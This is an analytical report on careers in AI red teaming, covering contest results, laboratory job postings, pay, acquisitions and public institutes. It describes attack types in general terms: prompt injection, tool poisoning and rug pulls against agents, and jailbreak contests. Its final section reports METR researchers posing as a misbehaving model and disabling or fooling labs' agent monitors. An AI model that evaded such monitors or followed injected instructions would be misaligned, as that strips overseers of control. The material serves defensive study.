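The contests used different models, tasks and rules for success, so their similar success rates do not show that they were equally hard. The rates also depend on the denominator. In the later contest, participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded. The paper on the 2025 contest reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

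Successful attacks cost less than $5 each, so laboratories have a clear reason to sponsor these contests, even after adding the cost of running them. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models. Participants were poorly paid. Even if each attempt took only one minute, the average person spent almost ten hours to earn $86, or less than $9 an hour.

### A few people do most of the work

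Averages hide how unevenly people took part. A chart by Dziemian and colleagues shows that the 50 most active people, 11% of the participants, accounted for about 88% of the attempts, the submissions and the successes. They had around 150 successes each, while the other 414 people averaged two or three.

The same chart suggests that the 50 led because they made more attempts, although Dziemian and colleagues write of a small number of skilled participants. If the leading 50 made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, their success rate per attempt was no higher than everyone else's. They made about 4,800 attempts each, compared with roughly 80 for everyone else.

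This reading depends on rounded figures. If the top 50 had made 86% of the attempts and had 90% of the successes, they would have succeeded about one and a half times as often per attempt as the rest. The 50 people with the most attempts also may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes. And the best participants may have spent much of their time on the most difficult models, which would make their success rate understate their skill. Still, the number of successes depends on both ability and time spent, so an employer judging ability also needs to know the number of attempts.

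Luck also plays a part. Suppose someone made 585 attempts, the average number, against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the contest, and each had a 0.5% chance of success. The probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁸⁵, or about 95%. A single success against that model is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the person can repeat it. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, and many failed the second time, even against the model on which they had first worked.

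In the reruns, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So a participant with five successes against a strong model may have found something more general than a participant with a hundred against a weak one.

One participant contributed a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 situations and on nine models. They would earn 63 points on a scoreboard that counts successes, but a researcher would count them as one discovery, and an important one because it suggests that several companies' models share a weakness.

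### From the Arena to a job

Gray Swan (2025) reported that by June 2025 it had recruited more than ten contractors, "multiple full-time hires" and some interns directly from among the Arena's participants, and had paid out over $370,000 in prizes. It published these figures to advertise Proving Ground, a series of weekly practice challenges that it called the fastest path to a career in AI red teaming. In another notice about Proving Ground, the company said it had connected "dozens of participants" to contracts and jobs, presumably counting work at other organisations.

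Even if all ten contractors had come from that spring's contest, they would be about one in 200 of its participants. The company does not report how many people it hired full-time, how long the contracts lasted or how much they paid. The Arena has led some people to paid work, but for most it has been a hobby with occasional prizes.

Kameron Bettridge is one of the few contestants whose story is public. According to Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers*, Bettridge was a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard Entertainment who had never been much of a supporter of AI and began attacking models for fun. In almost a year, Bettridge entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, at most $10 per challenge. Forbes notes that this isn't much for a well-paid engineer.

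Bettridge already worked in security, so the Arena was a way to practise on models without leaving that job. This route resembles Rehberger's, except that the organisers supplied the targets and Bettridge did not have to build a model or learn how training works. That makes it easier to start, but a participant could complete many challenges and still know little about how models work internally.

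In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, again on indirect prompt injection. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a prize pool of $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, 7.5 times that of the earlier contest. A press release headline in Gray Swan's *Latest News* presents the contest as a way to find "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". Beginners can now work through easier challenges all year and earn certificates. The company invites top performers to join its tests for clients.

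Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that one reason for this effort was that fewer people were now both able and willing to attack the models. In the first contest, in 2024, the targets were chatbots, and clever participants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge, since a participant may have to plant text on a web page or in a forum post, and the models have become more robust.

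Fredrikson also said that an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become "pretty competent without years and years of experience". Both statements can be true if competence is enough for the simpler attacks and only a few people can manage the difficult ones. But Gray Swan needs a steady supply of participants, so it has a reason to make entry look easy. The size of its community is uncertain. Kahn gives about 15,000, based on membership of its chat channel, while Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* claims more than 23,000. By either count, the 50 people who did most of the work in the earlier contest were less than 1% of the community.

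Other companies have started competing for the same people's attention. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) held its own $100,000 AI security challenge from 31 August to 29 September.

### What a high rank proves

A good CTF result from before 2025 was solid evidence that a team could find and exploit flaws under time pressure. A similar result from an open online contest in 2026 may show only that the team had capable agents and the money to run them. Results from supervised contests that exclude AI are still better evidence of a team's own skill.

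Even an honest CTF result leaves out much of a security tester's work. Include Security's tester points out that a CTF puzzle is small and has one intended solution, and that the flag confirms success immediately. On a client's system, a tester has to search a vast amount of code for an unknown number of flaws, decide whether an oddity is a flaw or a deliberate choice, avoid systems outside the agreement and write a report that the client can use. Research differs even more from a CTF, because a CTF player knows from the start that there is something to find, while a researcher first has to find a question worth asking, as Carlini and colleagues did in their extraction study.

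Arena contests are closer to research in this respect. Nobody plants a solution, and the organisers may not know whether a new model has a particular weakness until a participant finds it. A participant who finds a general attack, like the one behind the 63 successes, has learned something the model's developer probably did not know.

But the participants in the indirect prompt injection contest did only part of the research. Anthropic proposed the contest, and Gray Swan's staff ran it and wrote the paper, with advice from laboratories and government institutes. The organisers decided how much the attacker should know, what counted as success and how to stop people from choosing targets by name. Afterwards the researchers removed duplicates, selected 2,679 attacks, ran them against 15 models and compared the results. That work required skills in experiment design and statistics, which machine-learning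 researchers learn but which a place on the leaderboard doesn't demonstrate.

The Melbourne lawyer reached the top of the original Arena without a technical profession, so a high rank there was not by itself proof of expertise in machine learning or security. It did show a talent for finding words that make a model misbehave, which many trained researchers lack. Nasr and colleagues found that people with this talent often beat automated attacks. A laboratory that already has good experimenters may want such a person.

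Automation could weaken these rankings as well. Gray Swan itself sells Shade, a program that attacks models automatically. If participants can run many similar programs, the number of successful attacks will depend on their computing budgets, as it already does in open CTFs.

An employer could learn more by asking a highly ranked candidate to explain why an attack worked, predict which other models it would affect, and measure its success rate over repeated trials. Hackfest's puzzle designers similarly questioned teams they found suspicious, because a player who has only copied an agent's answer will struggle to explain it. Gray Swan can learn even more when it invites people to join tests for clients, because it can watch them work on real systems rather than preset puzzles.

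## What AI laboratories ask for and what they pay

Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, rarely mention hacking competitions when they advertise for people to attack their systems. Of six postings open in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, only one lists competition results, as an optional qualification. The companies mostly want work experience, usually much more in one field, machine learning or offensive security, than in the other.

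OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* listing comes closest to describing a hybrid researcher. The job covers cybersecurity and model evaluation (designing tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). OpenAI wants "a strong foundation in one and enough fluency in the other" to work with colleagues in both fields.

Three of the postings are for security engineers. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* is for a senior penetration tester, who would attack agents such as Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) covers flaws in the company's products and ways of abusing them, including fraud. Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) involves testing agents before Google launches them.

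The remaining two are research posts. OpenAI's *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming* builds software that continually attacks models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* studies how well models can hack and builds defences. Anthropic first advertised its post in January 2026, but OpenAI does not date its postings.

| Post | Date | Team | Years required | Degree | Annual pay before equity |
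|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, red team specialist | Undated | Intelligence and Investigations | None stated | None stated | $198,000–$320,000 |
| OpenAI, agent products | Undated | Security | 7 | None stated | $347,000–$490,000 |
| OpenAI, automated red teaming | Undated | Preparedness (research on extreme risks) | None stated | None stated | $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic, safeguards | 10 July 2026, updated 21 August | Safeguards | Depends on level | Bachelor's or equivalent | $320,000–$405,000 |
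| Anthropic, frontier red team | 26 January 2026, later revised | Frontier Red Team | Depends on level | Bachelor's or equivalent | $320,000–$850,000, later $320,000–$485,000 |
| Google DeepMind, agentic red team | 2 July 2026 | DeepMind Security | 5 | Bachelor's or equivalent | $174,000–$253,000, plus a 15% target bonus |

The work itself divides as follows:

| Post | Background | Machine-learning tasks | Security tasks |
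|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, red team specialist | Depth in security or model evaluation | Measure models' hacking ability and test their safeguards | Judge whether a result would help a real attacker; test agents for prompt injection |
| OpenAI, agent products | Penetration testing of complex systems | Find flaws where models meet tools and applications | Test websites, cloud services and user permissions; review code |
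| OpenAI, automated red teaming | Applied research with language models and agents | Search automatically for ways past safety filters; turn successful attacks into training data | Define threats with the specialists in each kind of risk |
| Anthropic, safeguards | Penetration testing, plus experience of jailbreaking | Test agents and automate the tests | Imitate real attackers from first access to final goal |
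| Anthropic, frontier red team | Deep security expertise, plus research with agents | Run experiments on what models can do unaided | Build tools that find and repair flaws in software |
| Google DeepMind, agentic red team | Red teaming, offensive security or adversarial machine learning | Attack models over several turns; study data poisoning | Review designs early; test whether an agent can misuse its tools |

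None of the six requires a doctorate. Anthropic says on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that about half of its technical staff have doctorates and about half had no earlier experience of machine learning. Some of its employees never went to college.

Four of the six postings mention prompt injection. Only Google mentions data poisoning, and none mentions model extraction. Like Rehberger's work, most of these jobs deal with finished products. The companies probably leave poisoning and extraction to other teams, such as those that prepare training data or ban fraudulent accounts.

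Anthropic's frontier red teamers mainly use models against ordinary software, and OpenAI's specialist spends most of the time measuring how much a model would help a hacker and whether its safeguards hold. Because much of the work does not involve attacking models, "red team" in a job title is a poor guide for someone who wants to study attacks on AI systems.

### Research posts and security-engineering posts

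The research posts call for people who can design a good experiment and use the result to improve a model. In its automated red-teaming posting, OpenAI asks for evaluations that are "reproducible, interpretable, and hard to fool", and lists security research only as "nice to have". It also treats security research as optional for its *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, a job devoted to preventing hackers from misusing its models. Candidates need experience with deep learning, methods for tuning language models, and building safeguards against abuse. For its *Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training*, the company wants at least four years in AI safety, in areas such as adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them). A doctorate is welcome, but another degree in a relevant subject is enough.

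For security-engineering posts, laboratories judge applicants mainly on their record of breaking real systems and helping to repair them. OpenAI's agent-products engineer needs seven years of testing experience, while a background in AI or data science is listed only among the "bonus points". The candidate must also already know the flaws peculiar to AI products. OpenAI names prompt injection and the confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its own permissions on the attacker's behalf, such as an email agent tricked into forwarding an invoice to a stranger.

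Anthropic wants its safeguards engineer to have a public body of work, such as blog posts, published bug bounty reports or CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. Rehberger's month of posts about coding agents would fit that description. Someone with a new PhD in adversarial machine learning and several attack papers would probably fall short, because Anthropic also requires hands-on skill with tools for testing websites. A contestant from the Gray Swan Arena would have jailbreaking experience but might have published nothing. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they lack some of the qualifications.

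The division is less strict at Anthropic and Google than at OpenAI. Anthropic's frontier red-team job is a research post, but the company asks for deep security expertise as well as research experience with agents. Google accepts five years' experience in either profession if the candidate has written attacks on generative models. Anthropic tells people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have as much influence on research. It says that all its papers have engineers among their authors.

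OpenAI is also changing what it expects of a senior tester. For its *Offensive Security Agent Engineer* role, it wants an expert hacker who has also built agent systems and who would create agents to test the company's own infrastructure continuously. The role pays the same as the agent-products engineer role. The work is closer to software engineering than to machine-learning research, since the engineer builds tools and tests around a model and doesn't train one. A penetration tester could probably learn to do this faster than they could learn the mathematics behind a gradient-based attack.

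### What the hiring teams said they needed

In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Robert Heaton (2025) described the recruits the team wanted in February of that year. One group would build and run evaluations. They would write isolated environments in which a model could safely attempt dangerous tasks, software to analyze the results, and agent programs that get the best performance out of a model. Heaton thought this work ideal for generalist engineers interested in AI. They did not have to be security experts, because specialists inside and outside the company would supply that knowledge.

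Each researcher in the other group would work on autonomy, biosecurity or cybersecurity. They would work out how a model could cause serious harm, design tests for the abilities it would need, run large experiments and predict when those abilities might appear. The cybersecurity researcher would therefore have to think like an attacker and also design experiments.

Heaton wrote that the team would "keep looking until we find the right people", but did not say that people with both kinds of knowledge were especially hard to find. The notice describes a general shortage of staff, much of it in engineering. It is also an advertisement, and recruiters have little reason to discuss failed searches in one.

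Heaton, who works from London, advertised the cybersecurity post in San Francisco and Seattle. By 2026 Anthropic was hiring for it only in San Francisco and required recruits to move there before starting, which excluded anyone unwilling to move, even if their expertise was scarce.

Anthropic's Safeguards team has recruited from both machine learning and offensive security. In *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, written after the release of Claude 4 Opus, the team sought machine-learning experts to work on the filters that check the model's conversations for dangerous material. In July 2026 it was advertising for a red-team engineer with experience in penetration testing. A team can therefore hire specialists separately and have them work together, although the red-team engineer still needs to know how to jailbreak a model.

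Anthropic also hires people who know a dangerous subject but may know little about machine learning or offensive security. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for preventing misuse of its models, in subjects from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. Most paid in the middle to upper $200,000s, below the $320,000 minimum for the safeguards red teamer. A company spokesperson told Axios that such experts test the systems before release.

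### What the pay ranges show

OpenAI pays senior security engineers and senior researchers about the same. The security engineer for agent products earns $347,000 to $490,000, and the two research posts on cybersecurity risks and robustness pay $380,000 to $500,000. The red team specialist earns at most $320,000, even though OpenAI wrote that posting for people with some knowledge of both fields.

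OpenAI may still value the combination. The specialist job has no minimum years of experience, so it is probably more junior, and it belongs to a team that investigates abuse. The agent-products engineer also needs some knowledge of AI. OpenAI seems to pay most for deep expertise in one field, with a working knowledge of the other required for some jobs and a bonus for others.

Google's salaries look low beside those of its rivals. Even with the 15% target bonus, its range is about $200,000 to $291,000, below Anthropic's minimum of $320,000. Google also offers equity, so the gap in total pay may be smaller than the gap in salary.

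In February 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000. The later range of $380,000 to $500,000 raised the minimum by 29% and the maximum by 12%. An undated copy of Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team* gives $166,000 to $244,000, and both ends of the range posted in July are 4 to 5% higher. An earlier version of OpenAI's agent-products posting started at $277,600, but OpenAI labelled that figure as part of "multiple ranges". The later version's higher minimum may therefore only mean that the company stopped considering less senior candidates.

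Anthropic, by contrast, lowered the top of the range in a later version of its frontier red-team posting, from $850,000 to $485,000. The company may have split one broad posting into two levels. On 15 July it posted *Lead, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, a job running its research on defensive cybersecurity, at $485,000 to $690,000, a range that starts where the researcher's revised range ends. A pay cut is unlikely, because a list on a job site, *AI Red Teaming & Offensive Security*, still showed $850,000 for two other posts on the same team while giving the lower figure for this one.

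A candidate could learn little from the original range, because the highest salary was more than two and a half times the lowest.

### Interviews

Candidates who describe Anthropic's interviews say that the company tests programming hard, even for security jobs. One of the reviews in Glassdoor's *Senior Security Engineer Interview* (2026) lists seven stages in 2025:

1. a timed programming test done at home, to build a simple storage system
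2. a call with a recruiter
3. live programming, to write a program that fetches many web pages at once
4. a system-design problem, to make a language-model service handle 100,000 requests a second
5. a review of a design document
6. a second call with a recruiter, about career goals
7. an interview about fit with the company's culture

The candidate did not get past the design problem or the document review, so the account of the later stages presumably comes from the recruiter. None of the programming tasks involved finding a flaw.

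Another candidate, who interviewed in San Francisco in June 2026, praised the friendly interviewers and clear communication but was surprised by the coding and design tests. The design interviewer did not understand security well, so he asked the candidate not to go into much detail on it. The candidate got no offer. A third reviewer described an application form with several screening questions and a question about motivation, which Anthropic reportedly weighs heavily. One question was whether the applicant used existing tools for DNS, the internet's system of names and addresses, or wrote their own.

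Exponent's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Interview Experience* is a senior engineer's account of applying to the department that employs the safeguards red teamer. The candidate took a difficult preliminary test, then went through five rounds: a talk with the hiring manager, two coding interviews, a system design interview and an interview on the company's values. The candidate found the values interview the strangest, "almost like a therapy session".

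These are a few anonymous accounts of one company, and none is about a post with "red team" in the title. Rejected candidates may also be more likely to complain. Still, two of the security candidates independently reported being tested on general programming and system design, which is a problem for a penetration tester who writes code slowly, as Rehberger once did. Anthropic lets candidates look things up during live coding but advises them to know the basic syntax. It gives no feedback on interviews and usually makes candidates wait twelve months before reapplying.

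The application form for the Frontier Red Team is better suited to finding a researcher. Anthropic asks applicants to propose three projects in a sentence or two each, and to name the most pressing problems involving both cybersecurity and frontier models. This is one of the few parts of the hiring process that directly tests whether someone can find a good research question. An applicant could have a model draft the answers, though, so the interviewers would have to ask about them.

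### Access to models, computing power and influence

One of the laboratories' main attractions is access to models before anyone else has them, which universities and consultancies cannot match. Anthropic says the lead's team will study models more advanced than Mythos. An outsider who wants to know what an unreleased model can do has to wait for the company's report. According to Heaton, the Frontier Red Team also works with leading experts in each of its subjects and with people in national security.

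Computing power is another attraction. One of the lead's sample projects is a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities using "tens of trillions of tokens". Few academic groups could pay for that much text from a frontier model.

Anthropic offers newcomers a smaller version of the same package through its fellowship. For groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered fellows $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month), plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The possible mentors included Carlini and two researchers who worked with him on the Firefox study, Evyatar Ben Asher and Keane Lucas. More than 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. Anthropic has no internships, so the fellowship is one of the few ways it can see a beginner's research before offering a job.

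The laboratories also promise influence over a model or product before its release, which was the main reason Carlini gave for choosing Anthropic. Google's red teamers join product teams at the design stage and keep a library of attacks that helps set the criteria for releasing new models. Google DeepMind expects the head of that team, who directs both AI researchers and offensive security engineers, to influence launch decisions across the company. OpenAI's robustness researcher puts new methods into the training of its main models, and Anthropic's lead would help decide who gets access to advanced hacking abilities. None of the companies promises that a red team can stop a launch, so a candidate who cares about influence could usefully ask when a team last delayed one.

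OpenAI offers up to 24 weeks of paid leave to parents who give birth and 20 weeks to other parents, while Anthropic offers 22 weeks. Anthropic also matches employees' equity donations to charity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. The match may appeal to people who took the job because they worry about the dangers of AI.

### Secrecy and publication

Laboratories restrict what their red teamers can say about the work. Anthropic wants frontier red teamers who are comfortable with sensitive projects that require discretion. OpenAI requires the specialist to keep non-public information confidential. It may also withdraw an offer after a background check.

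In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the three had accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety. Red teamers are in a similar position because they may learn of serious weaknesses that their employer has not disclosed. An independent researcher such as Rehberger can threaten to publish when a company fails to act, but an employee who did so would risk dismissal.

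Anthropic does publish some of the Frontier Red Team's research on a website, and its job postings cite several of the team's reports. But the lead will decide the publishing strategy and is to "shut down and avoid low-impact research or research communication". That rule might exclude a careful study of a minor weakness that a university would be glad to publish. OpenAI says in its automated red-teaming posting that it wants people motivated by reducing risk, "not just publishing cool results". Carlini's complaints about DeepMind's approval process suggest that such rules matter to some of the people the laboratories most want.

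Anthropic requires a public record for the safeguards engineer job, but much of what the engineer then discovers will concern Anthropic's own products and may never become public. After several years, the engineer could be much more skilled but have little new work to show the next employer.

### What a posting leaves out

The person a company hires may be quite different from the one its posting describes. None of these companies says how many people applied or what backgrounds the successful candidates had. OpenAI's agent-products posting had been open for six months when the job site listed it. The company may have found no one suitable or used the same posting to hire several people.

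Companies also reuse old text in job postings. Google's posting for an expert in attacking agents includes a paragraph about a software engineer who builds tests from 2D and 3D games and tries new algorithms on robots. That paragraph seems to come from a general DeepMind job description, so the job probably involves little work with robots.

The value of equity is the largest gap in the pay figures. OpenAI calls its equity "generous" without giving an amount. Anthropic was still private when it published these postings, so its shares had no public market price. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before selling shares to the public. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, do have a market price, but Google warns that grants are discretionary and not guaranteed. Two offers with the same salary could therefore differ greatly in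 total value.

Job postings also leave out what candidates negotiate individually. None mentions assurances about publication like those Carlini obtained. The Safeguards candidate on Exponent already had offers from other companies, so the recruiter fit the remaining interviews into about a week. A rival offer may well improve the pay too, but the account appeared before the candidate received a decision. A laboratory may hire the best-known researchers without advertising a job at all.

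## University groups, start-ups and public institutes as rival employers

Start-ups, universities, nonprofits and government institutes also recruit people who can attack AI systems. Most pay less than the frontier laboratories, but some offer things a laboratory cannot, such as a free choice of research questions or early access to several competitors' models.

### Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan

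Gray Swan, which runs the Arena contests, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its company page, *Research-First AI Security*, lists two co-founders among its leaders, chief executive Matt Fredrikson and chief scientist Zico Kolter. The company tests models for the laboratories and sells other businesses software that automatically attacks their AI products or blocks attacks on them while they are running. Laboratories have cited its research team in system cards, the reports they publish about new models.

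Gray Swan had about 50 employees in September 2026, according to its job posting *Red Team Engineer*. The engineer designs scenarios for the Arena, attacks clients' agents and writes reports on the results. The engineer also helps run the contests, for example by detecting cheating and handing out prizes.

Applicants to Gray Swan need at least a year in AI red teaming, adversarial machine learning or related security research, and a background in conventional security research, CTFs or penetration testing. Experience as an Arena contestant counts in their favour. A computer science degree and the ability to write code that automates tests are optional. OpenAI wants seven years of testing experience for its agent-products job, so Gray Swan is a more realistic first employer for an Arena contestant like Kameron Bettridge.

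In August, a job site showed an earlier version of Gray Swan's *Red Team Engineer* posting, with pay of $110,000 to $290,000. By September the top figure had dropped to $185,000, although the job description was the same. The August version also listed a 90-minute live coding interview in which candidates had to use AI for some tasks and work without it on others. The September version lists a technical interview or a talk with the hiring manager, plus an assessment. The company may have decided to hire someone less senior.

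Even $290,000 is less than $320,000, the bottom of Anthropic's pay range for its safeguards red teamer. Gray Swan adds a bonus and equity. The equity could become valuable if a larger company buys the start-up, as has happened to several others in the same business.

### ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs

Invariant Labs spun out of ETH Zurich in 2024, and the security company Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). Snyk sells tools that find security flaws in software as programmers write it, and has more than 4,500 customers. In its announcement, Snyk (2025) also described Invariant as an ETH Zurich spin-off and named four leaders: chief executive Marc Fischer, Luca Beurer-Kellner, and the professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr. Tramèr had helped write the extraction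 study and the study of lapsed web domains.

Snyk credits Invariant with discovering and naming two attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An agent learns what a tool does by reading a description from the tool's author. In tool poisoning, that description contains instructions to the agent that the user normally doesn't see. In a rug pull, the author changes a tool after the user has approved it.

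A penetration tester would recognise the rug pull, because attackers have long slipped malicious code into updates of trusted software. Tool poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, so spotting it took some understanding of how models treat the text they read. Academic researchers found both by looking closely at the ordinary software around the model. Sinha and colleagues found that published work on AI red teaming lacked this kind of scrutiny.

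### Buying a product or a team

Snyk presented its purchase of Invariant partly as a way to acquire staff. It said the deal deepened the "research bench" of Snyk Labs, its new research arm, and brought in "a talented team of preeminent researchers". Snyk was also buying Guardrails, an Invariant product that checks an agent's behaviour against security rules, and wanted to add this kind of protection to the platform it sells.

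The Israeli security company Check Point gave similar reasons for buying Lakera, which has headquarters in Zurich and San Francisco. David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021, according to Check Point's announcement. Lakera is known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game supplies the company with new attacks, much as the Arena does for Gray Swan. On its blog, Check Point praised the research team for publishing papers and pointed to its members' experience at Google and Meta and in the aerospace industry. It also chose Lakera's Zurich office for its global AI security centre. Check Point probably wanted to keep the staff and recruit more people in Zurich, since a buyer interested only in the software could have moved the work to Israel.

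The price suggests that Check Point wanted more than Lakera's staff. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* gives $300 million as an estimate, since Check Point did not disclose the figure. That would have paid 75 researchers $400,000 a year for ten years. Unless such people were nearly impossible to recruit one at a time, much of the money must have been for the product, the customers and the time saved. CTech describes a wave of similar deals, in which Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex.

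OpenAI, a frontier laboratory, bought Promptfoo, which makes an open-source program that developers use to test AI applications, including by attacking them. Its founders came from industry rather than a university group. Ian Webster had been a senior software engineer at the chat company Discord, and Michael D'Angelo had run engineering at Smile Identity, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. They started the company in 2024 to help developers test their applications systematically. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they write that they soon realised attacks were the biggest obstacle for large companies that wanted to release AI products.

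When OpenAI agreed to buy the company, more than 350,000 developers had used the program and 130,000 were using it each month. Investors had put in about $22 million and valued the company at about $119 million. D'Angelo wrote that the team would keep building inside Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that use agents. The deal therefore brought OpenAI both the program and the engineers who knew it best. It also gave OpenAI control of a program that customers use to test its competitors' models, though the founders promised to keep it open source and continue serving existing users.

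Buying a team is attractive to a company that struggles to find hybrid researchers. A start-up such as Invariant already has people from both fields who have worked together, and the buyer doesn't have to guess from interviews whether they can find a new attack. But praise for the staff in an acquisition announcement is weak evidence that the company bought the start-up for them, because praise is easy to give and the announcement appears before anyone has had time to leave. The share of founders and researchers still there two years later would be better evidence.

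The study of twelve defences, published in October 2025, still listed Tramèr's affiliation as ETH Zurich, four months after Snyk bought Invariant. Snyk may have gained Tramèr's advice, but Tramèr stayed at the university. Fischer, who was running Invariant, said the team was excited to join Snyk. A company that buys a university spin-off may therefore hire the full-time staff while the professors stay at the university and train the next group.

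### What universities can offer

A professor has more freedom than most company researchers to choose what to study. Anthropic, for example, expects the head of its frontier cybersecurity research to stop projects that seem to have little impact. A professor can spend years on a weakness that no company considers urgent, as long as somebody funds the work. Professors usually follow coordinated disclosure, but they don't need a company's permission to publish. Carlini found that permission hard to get at DeepMind.

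A university professor with six doctoral students can also pursue six questions at once, and the students take what they learn to later employers. Carlini got some of these benefits at Google by working with outside students, but that depended on Google's consent.

Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing between employers by holding two positions. Javier Rando belonged to both ETH Zurich and Anthropic during the poisoning study, and Vechev and Tramèr helped lead Invariant while they were professors. Someone with two positions can use a company's models for one project and publish another from the university. The disadvantages are divided time and conflicts of interest. For example, a professor who publishes tests of defences while owning part of a company that sells one would need to disclose that stake.

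Pay is the universities' greatest weakness. The Alan Turing Institute isn't a university, but its salaries are a rough guide to academic pay. In June 2026 it advertised for an offensive security researcher at £45,505 to £51,465 a year, on a two-year contract. Anthropic's fellowship, which is open to beginners, paid $3,850 a week that summer, equivalent to about $200,000 a year, or around three times the Turing researcher's pay.

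The Turing job is open to people from many backgrounds. Applicants need practical ability in an area such as penetration testing or exploit development, and can offer certificates or experience instead of a degree. They also need a record of research output, which can be disclosed vulnerabilities or CTF results instead of publications. Deep knowledge of machine learning is "welcome but not required", because the researcher can learn more on the job. The research is mainly about how attackers could use AI against other systems, so it would not suit someone who wants to study poisoning or model extraction. The researcher also has to choose research questions and turn realistic attacks into testable hypotheses, which most penetration testers never have to do.

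The researcher joins the Alan Turing Institute's Offensive Security Unit, part of a government programme called the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The institute also advertised for someone to lead the unit, at £70,179 to £85,000, again for two years. Both posts require eligibility for Developed Vetting, a demanding security clearance. Applicants for the researcher post must give their nationality and country of birth, and state whether they have lived in the UK for the past ten years. These conditions rule out many of the people who train at places like ETH Zurich, even those who would accept the salary.

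Academics also have trouble getting enough computing power. Anthropic gave each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing, well over twice the Turing researcher's highest monthly salary. Academics can do a lot with open models, and the extraction team checked its method on six of them. But when Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, their partners included Anthropic. An academic who wants to run an experiment of that size, or to attack a model before its release, generally needs a partner outside the university.

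There is little evidence on how many academics leave. Carlini has worked only for companies since finishing a doctorate, Rando has been affiliated with both ETH Zurich and Anthropic, though it is unclear which came first, and Tramèr stayed at ETH Zurich. These cases suggest that younger researchers move towards the AI laboratories while established professors stay and work with industry on the side, but three careers are too few to establish a pattern. A better test would trace everyone who finished a doctorate in groups like David Wagner's at Berkeley, including those who never became well known.

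### A government red team

Independent evaluators examine the laboratories' models from outside. They can offer researchers access to unreleased models from several competing companies, which a laboratory cannot.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, is hiring researchers for its Misuse Red Team through a posting open until 30 September 2026. The team attacks the safeguards meant to stop people from using models for dangerous purposes, and reports what it finds to British officials and to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also develops automated attacks and studies data poisoning. Xander Davies, who worked on the poisoning study with Souly, leads the team with Eric Winsor.

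The institute is mainly looking for machine-learning researchers. Its list of useful experience starts with hands-on research on language models and papers at leading machine-learning conferences. Red teaming "against any kind of system" appears further down, as something strong candidates may also have. The institute distinguishes research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who build the systems that run them, but lets people move between the two. A machine-learning researcher could probably learn a good deal about security there, because the red team is dedicated to attacks.

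In some ways the institute competes more directly with universities than with laboratories. It promises freedom to do research without product pressure, opportunities to publish, and money for conferences and outside collaborations. It also provides plenty of computing power, and access to models that a university would not see before release. However, its researchers cannot have their own doctoral students, and some of the weaknesses they find in unreleased models will presumably stay confidential for a while.

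### METR's work inside the laboratories

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are likely to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. One of its donors, the UK AI Security Institute, competes with it for staff.

Some of METR's recent work is close to a conventional penetration test. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's own agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent does much of its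 planning in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. A tester who didn't know this about agents could still have found the weak monitors, but would have overstated the danger.

METR's *Updates* describe a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

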